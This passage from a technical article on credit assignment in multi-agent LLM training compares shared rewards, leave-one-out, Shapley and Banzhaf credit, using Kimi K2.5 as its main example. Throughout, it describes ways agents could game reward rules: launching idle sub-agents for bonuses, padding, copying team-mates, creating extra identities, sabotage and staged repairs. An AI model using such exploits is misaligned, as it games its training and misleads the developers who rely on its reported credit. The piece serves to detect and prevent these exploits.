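The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the solution, and $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for launching sub-agents. On its own, the launch bonus encourages what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The third term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, therefore rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents complete their subtasks. The weights on the two bonuses, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training.

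The completion reward doesn't rule out idle sub-agents, since an orchestrator can assign trivial subtasks. Suppose it learns to launch ten sub-agents that each only have to reply "done", and that this earns both bonuses in full. If the distraction lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, the trick still raises the expected reward as long as $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ exceeds 0.1. If the combined weight falls steadily from 0.4 to zero over 1,000 updates, the trick works until update 750, which leaves 250 updates to unlearn it. If the weight reaches zero at update 500 instead, the trick stops working at update 375.

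The schedule therefore matters a great deal, but Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published it, or the details of the optimiser, data and ablations needed to reproduce the training. Moonshot reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, and that the swarm raised the score on a wide-ranging search benchmark from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the time needed by a factor of up to 4.5. But these benchmark figures compare the swarm with a single agent, so we can't tell from them how much the bonuses or their removal contributed. The video-editing agent described earlier is better evidence, because the same training went wrong there when the auxiliary reward stayed in place.

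Agents may not learn a behaviour if developers remove its bonus too early, and may keep a bad habit if they remove it too late. Zhang found no method that adjusts the weights automatically from measurements taken during training, so developers set them by hand. Even a perfect schedule doesn't remove the incentives in the main credit rule or give the orchestrator a reason to drop idle sub-agents that don't affect the result.

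### Keep the comparison out of the agent's reach

Leave-one-out credit is safe from sabotage only if an agent can't affect the score of the run that leaves it out. The training system therefore has to restore files, databases, long-term memory and usage quotas before every re-run, and give each re-run its own copy.

A developer can check for leaks without computing any credit. The agent to be removed writes a random codeword everywhere it can, and the developer searches the restored system for it. To detect other state that the reset missed, such as a used-up quota, the developer has the team repeat many runs from restored snapshots with nothing changed. If the average score differs from the original average by more than chance would explain, the reset is incomplete.

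Agents should also be unable to influence the stand-in for a missing agent. Yang and colleagues require a fixed baseline policy, which means choosing the stand-in before training and freezing its weights. The stand-in must also read only inputs that the agent can't alter, or the agent could sabotage it with unreadable column names. Chen and colleagues use the current agents to generate alternatives and finish the runs, but freeze a snapshot of the agents' weights within each training iteration. This also works, because nothing in the run being evaluated can change the snapshot.

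The main drawback is the additional runs. Some actions also can't be undone, such as sending an email or editing a public website. A developer can replace such services with simulations, but agents may learn habits that suit only the simulation. Where simulation isn't possible, counterfactual credit has no guarantee against gaming. Clean resets don't fully protect the Shapley value from gaming either, because it also rewards an agent for what it adds to smaller teams.

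### Match the rule to who can create identities

If the developer fixes the list of agents before training, the Shapley value's weakness to replication gives the agents nothing to exploit.

If agents can launch sub-agents, the developer should group names by owner, whether credit is leave-one-out or the Shapley value. Leave-one-out credit gives nothing for redundant copies, but it rewards splitting. If the Database agent divides its work between two sub-agents and the team needs both, each has a marginal contribution of 1, so together they collect 2 where one agent collected 1.

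Moonshot avoids the question by training only the orchestrator. The sub-agents in *Kimi K2.5* are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their outputs as observations, like the results of a web search. An extra sub-agent receives no credit of its own, and once the launch bonus is gone, it benefits the orchestrator only by improving the result. Moonshot says it chose this design to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training, but the design also stops replication. However, the sub-agents learn nothing during this training, even when their work decides the outcome.

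The hardest case is a team that includes outside agents, where the developer can't tell which names belong to the same owner. Zhang mentions a research preview in Kimi K2.6 that coordinates agents from different vendors. Training such a team on separate credits would raise the same problem as a data market. The raw Banzhaf value resists copies even when the developer doesn't know who owns them, but its rewards can become too small to learn from.

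None of these choices affects copying or sabotage between agents with different owners.

### Pay for progress, not activity

More sub-agents, tool calls or messages don't reliably mean more progress, though they are tempting to reward because they are easy to count. *SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many sub-agents different orchestrators ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and saved the most time.

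*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Moonshot's coding tool, Kimi Code, had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. Kimi Code set 17 sub-agents to investigate how the program behaved and assigned none to write the new version. Both works describe finished systems, so neither can show whether a training reward caused the behaviour.

One way to pay for progress is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in the estimated chance of success. Moonshot instead limits the time a run may take, measured in critical steps:

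$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

At each stage $t$, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and its three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 8, the count is 13. Splitting the 12-step job into two 6-step jobs lowers it to 11, because the slowest sub-agent then takes 10 steps. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website notes that launching more subtasks helps only if it shortens this critical path.

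An idle sub-agent that takes one step leaves the total at 13. The measure gives the orchestrator no reason to launch or avoid it, so discouraging waste requires a separate penalty.

A flat penalty for length can teach a model to give up on hard problems. Moonshot's Toggle, tested only on Kimi K2 Thinking, reduces this risk by alternating between two phases. In one phase, a correct answer to a problem the model usually solves is rewarded only if it stays within a length limit. The limit doesn't apply to harder problems or during the other phase. *Kimi K2.5* reports that Toggle shortened outputs by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance, and made repeated checks in the reasoning much rarer. The same approach might reduce padding in a team. A team could deliberately get a problem wrong often enough to avoid the limit, but this is unlikely to benefit it because it would give fewer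 correct answers.

Rewarding agents for progress requires a good estimate of progress, which is harder to obtain than a count of messages. An agent can still gain by inflating the estimate, or by causing a team-mate to make a mistake and then fixing it.

### Planting exploits before training

Before using a credit rule in training, a developer can test it on recorded runs by planting an exploit and checking whether credit goes up for the agent responsible.

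1. Record a set of runs, with snapshots that allow the system to restart from any message, and give each run a true score from a check that the agents can't see.
2. Make altered versions. In one, an agent copies a team-mate's message. In another, it also works under a second name. In another, it damages something that a team-mate needs.
3. Let the team continue from the altered point, so that the team score reflects the change.
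4. Calculate credit for both versions with the complete training procedure, including any judge, re-runs and rescaling.
5. Add up the credit for all names with the same owner. The rule fails if the owner's average credit rises and the average true score doesn't.

The results are easy to work out for a team of two solvers. In the first test, the copied message, solver A does the work and B writes "agreed", which the developer then replaces with a copy of A's answer. In the other two tests, both solvers do the work. A then adds a copy of itself in the second test, and in the third it damages a shared file, which lowers the team score from 1 to 0.8. In the rows marked "leaky", the comparison keeps B's copied text in the first test and the damaged file in the third.

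| Credit rule | Copied message: B's credit | Second identity: A's total credit | Damaged file: A's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out, clean re-run | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → −0.2 |
| Leave-one-out, leaky | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Shapley value, clean re-run | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.67 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Shapley value, leaky | 0 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.67 | 0.5 → 0.9 |
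| Banzhaf value, clean re-run | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

With a leaky comparison, the Shapley value fails all three tests. With clean re-runs, it fails only the second-identity test, which grouping identities by owner would fix. The shared reward passes that test only if the message that launches the copy receives the team score once. If the software adds a team score for each name, A's total rises from 1 to 2. Because of details like this, it is better to run the complete training procedure than to check the formula on paper.

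A rule that never rewarded anyone would also pass every test, so the developer should plant some helpful changes too, such as replacing A's wrong answer with a right one on a task that B can't solve. A's leave-one-out credit should then rise from 0 to 1. The developer should also plant a real repair and clear notes for a team-mate, because agents will learn to avoid either one if the rule lowers credit for it.

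Real runs are noisy, so the test needs many of them. If the difference in credit between the two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting an average gain of 0.05 takes about 400 pairs of runs (at two standard errors). The test can miss smaller gains that training can still find over thousands of updates.

Published experiments already include parts of this test. For example, Gao and colleagues tested a judge on single solutions that they had padded by hand, and Burnat and Davidson simulated attacks in a data market to test payments for data. Neither experiment covers a team of agents.

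Chen and colleagues tested credit in an agent team by comparing C3 with a reference based on separate continuations. The comparison measures accuracy on the messages that agents normally write. It may not reveal an exploit, because a faulty reset would distort the credit and the reference in the same way.

Planted exploits also cover only the tricks a developer thinks of, and only the agents as they were when the runs were recorded. Repeating the test on later checkpoints helps with the second problem. Run length also matters, and Zhang recommends evaluating training methods at the trace length of their intended use, since most academic methods train on traces of up to about a hundred decisions, while Moonshot reports traces of thousands.

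### What to log during training

Once training starts, the developer should log a true score that never enters any reward, as Park did with unit tests, and watch the over-reward gap. A widening gap means the agents are improving faster at pleasing the evaluator than at doing the task. A small gap isn't enough on its own, so the developer should also watch the true score.

The checks need to be frequent, because in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, training collapsed four steps after long, repetitive answers began to pass the check. They also need enough problems to measure the pass rate precisely. When the pass rate is near one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 50 problems and 2.5 with 400.

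The true score stops being independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose checkpoints or adjust weights, because this favours models that happen to do well on those problems. The developer can guard against this by keeping a second set of problems to use only at the end.

An agent can take credit from a team-mate without changing either the team score used in training or the true score, so the gap between those scores can't reveal it. To catch this, the developer can recalculate leave-one-out credit with clean re-runs on a small sample and compare its trend with that of the credit assigned in training. If the Database agent's training credit rises from 0.4 to 0.55 while its recalculated credit stays flat, the developer should examine its recent messages and any change in how many messages it writes or sub-agents it launches.

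### The case for a shared reward

When agents share one reward, they don't compete for individual credit, so an agent can gain from a copied message, a second name or a team-mate's failure only if the team score rises. The standard objections are that sharing rewards allows free-riding and makes learning noisy.

The free-riding objection to a shared team reward is weaker than it looks. If every role is necessary, as in the data-analysis team, an idle agent lowers the team score and therefore its own reward. If a team-mate could do the work alone, leave-one-out credit discourages free-riding no better than a shared reward does. The main argument for clean counterfactual credit is therefore that it reduces noise.

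Whether subtracting the Solver's solo score reduces noise depends on what training already subtracts. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* proves that this can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose the pair solves a problem 80% of the time and the Solver alone 50%. The joint score has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Subtracting an independent solo score from each attempt adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.41, so the Thinker's signal is noisier before the method's other rescaling.

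CCPO's results with GSPO are also mixed. It scored higher than the shared reward in seven of fifteen comparisons, lower in five and the same in three. With the model Olmo 3 7B, it scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500.

C3 reduces noise differently, by comparing messages that follow the same history. If one plan succeeds 75% of the time and another 25%, the score has a variance of 0.25 across both plans but only 0.19 within each. This reduction is modest for the Actor, but it can be larger late in a long run, when earlier messages have already decided much of the outcome. C3 also uses fewer tokens because it reuses the earlier messages. Chen and colleagues report that it used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method that trains a critic. But if eight continuations per task are divided among five messages, each message gets fewer than two alternatives, which is too few to compare.

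Shapley credit requires far more evaluations, whether the calculation covers all $2^n$ coalitions or only a sample of joining orders. The table shows how many additional evaluations each training run needs if results are not reused between sampled orders.

| Credit rule | 3 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value, 200 sampled orders | 600 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
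| Shapley value, exact | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Sampling also adds noise. If any one of ten agents can earn the full score alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, and estimating it from 200 sampled orders gives a standard error of 0.02, a fifth of its size. Yang and colleagues recommend Shapley credit for calibration in post-training and advise against it for the early stage.

Moonshot's orchestrator is the most prominent argument for doing without per-message credit. *Kimi K2.5* describes a training objective that gives every token in a run the same credit, the run's reward minus the group's average, even though a run can have up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Moonshot evidently had enough computing power to manage the resulting noise. But the orchestrator was the only agent that learned, so its success isn't evidence about free-riding among several learners. ReMA's lazy agent shows that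 free-riding can happen under a shared reward, though a flaw in the training formula was partly to blame. Fixing such flaws first is easier than introducing separate credits, and it gives the agents nothing new to exploit.

The final table shows how each rule changes an agent's incentive to use an exploit, assuming clean re-runs for leave-one-out credit and an accurate estimate of progress.

| Rule | Padding | Copying a team-mate | Extra identities | Sabotage | Staged repairs | Free-riding |
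|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified outcome dominant | Limited | Limited | Limited if one cap covers all of an owner's names | Limited | Limited | Unchanged |
| Auxiliary rewards only early in training | Removed later if a bonus caused it | Unchanged | Removed later if a bonus caused it | Unchanged | Removed later if a bonus caused it | Unchanged |
| Leave-one-out credit with clean re-runs | Removed | Removed | Removed for copies, but splitting still pays | Removed | Removed if the re-run leaves out all of the agent's messages | Unchanged |
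| Names grouped by owner | Unchanged | Unchanged | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Pay for each agent's own progress | Removed | Removed | Removed | Reduced, unless the damage first shows in a team-mate's message | Removed, unless a team-mate makes the error | Reduced |
| Shared reward | Removed | Removed | Removed if the launching message gets the team score once | Removed | Removed | Unchanged |
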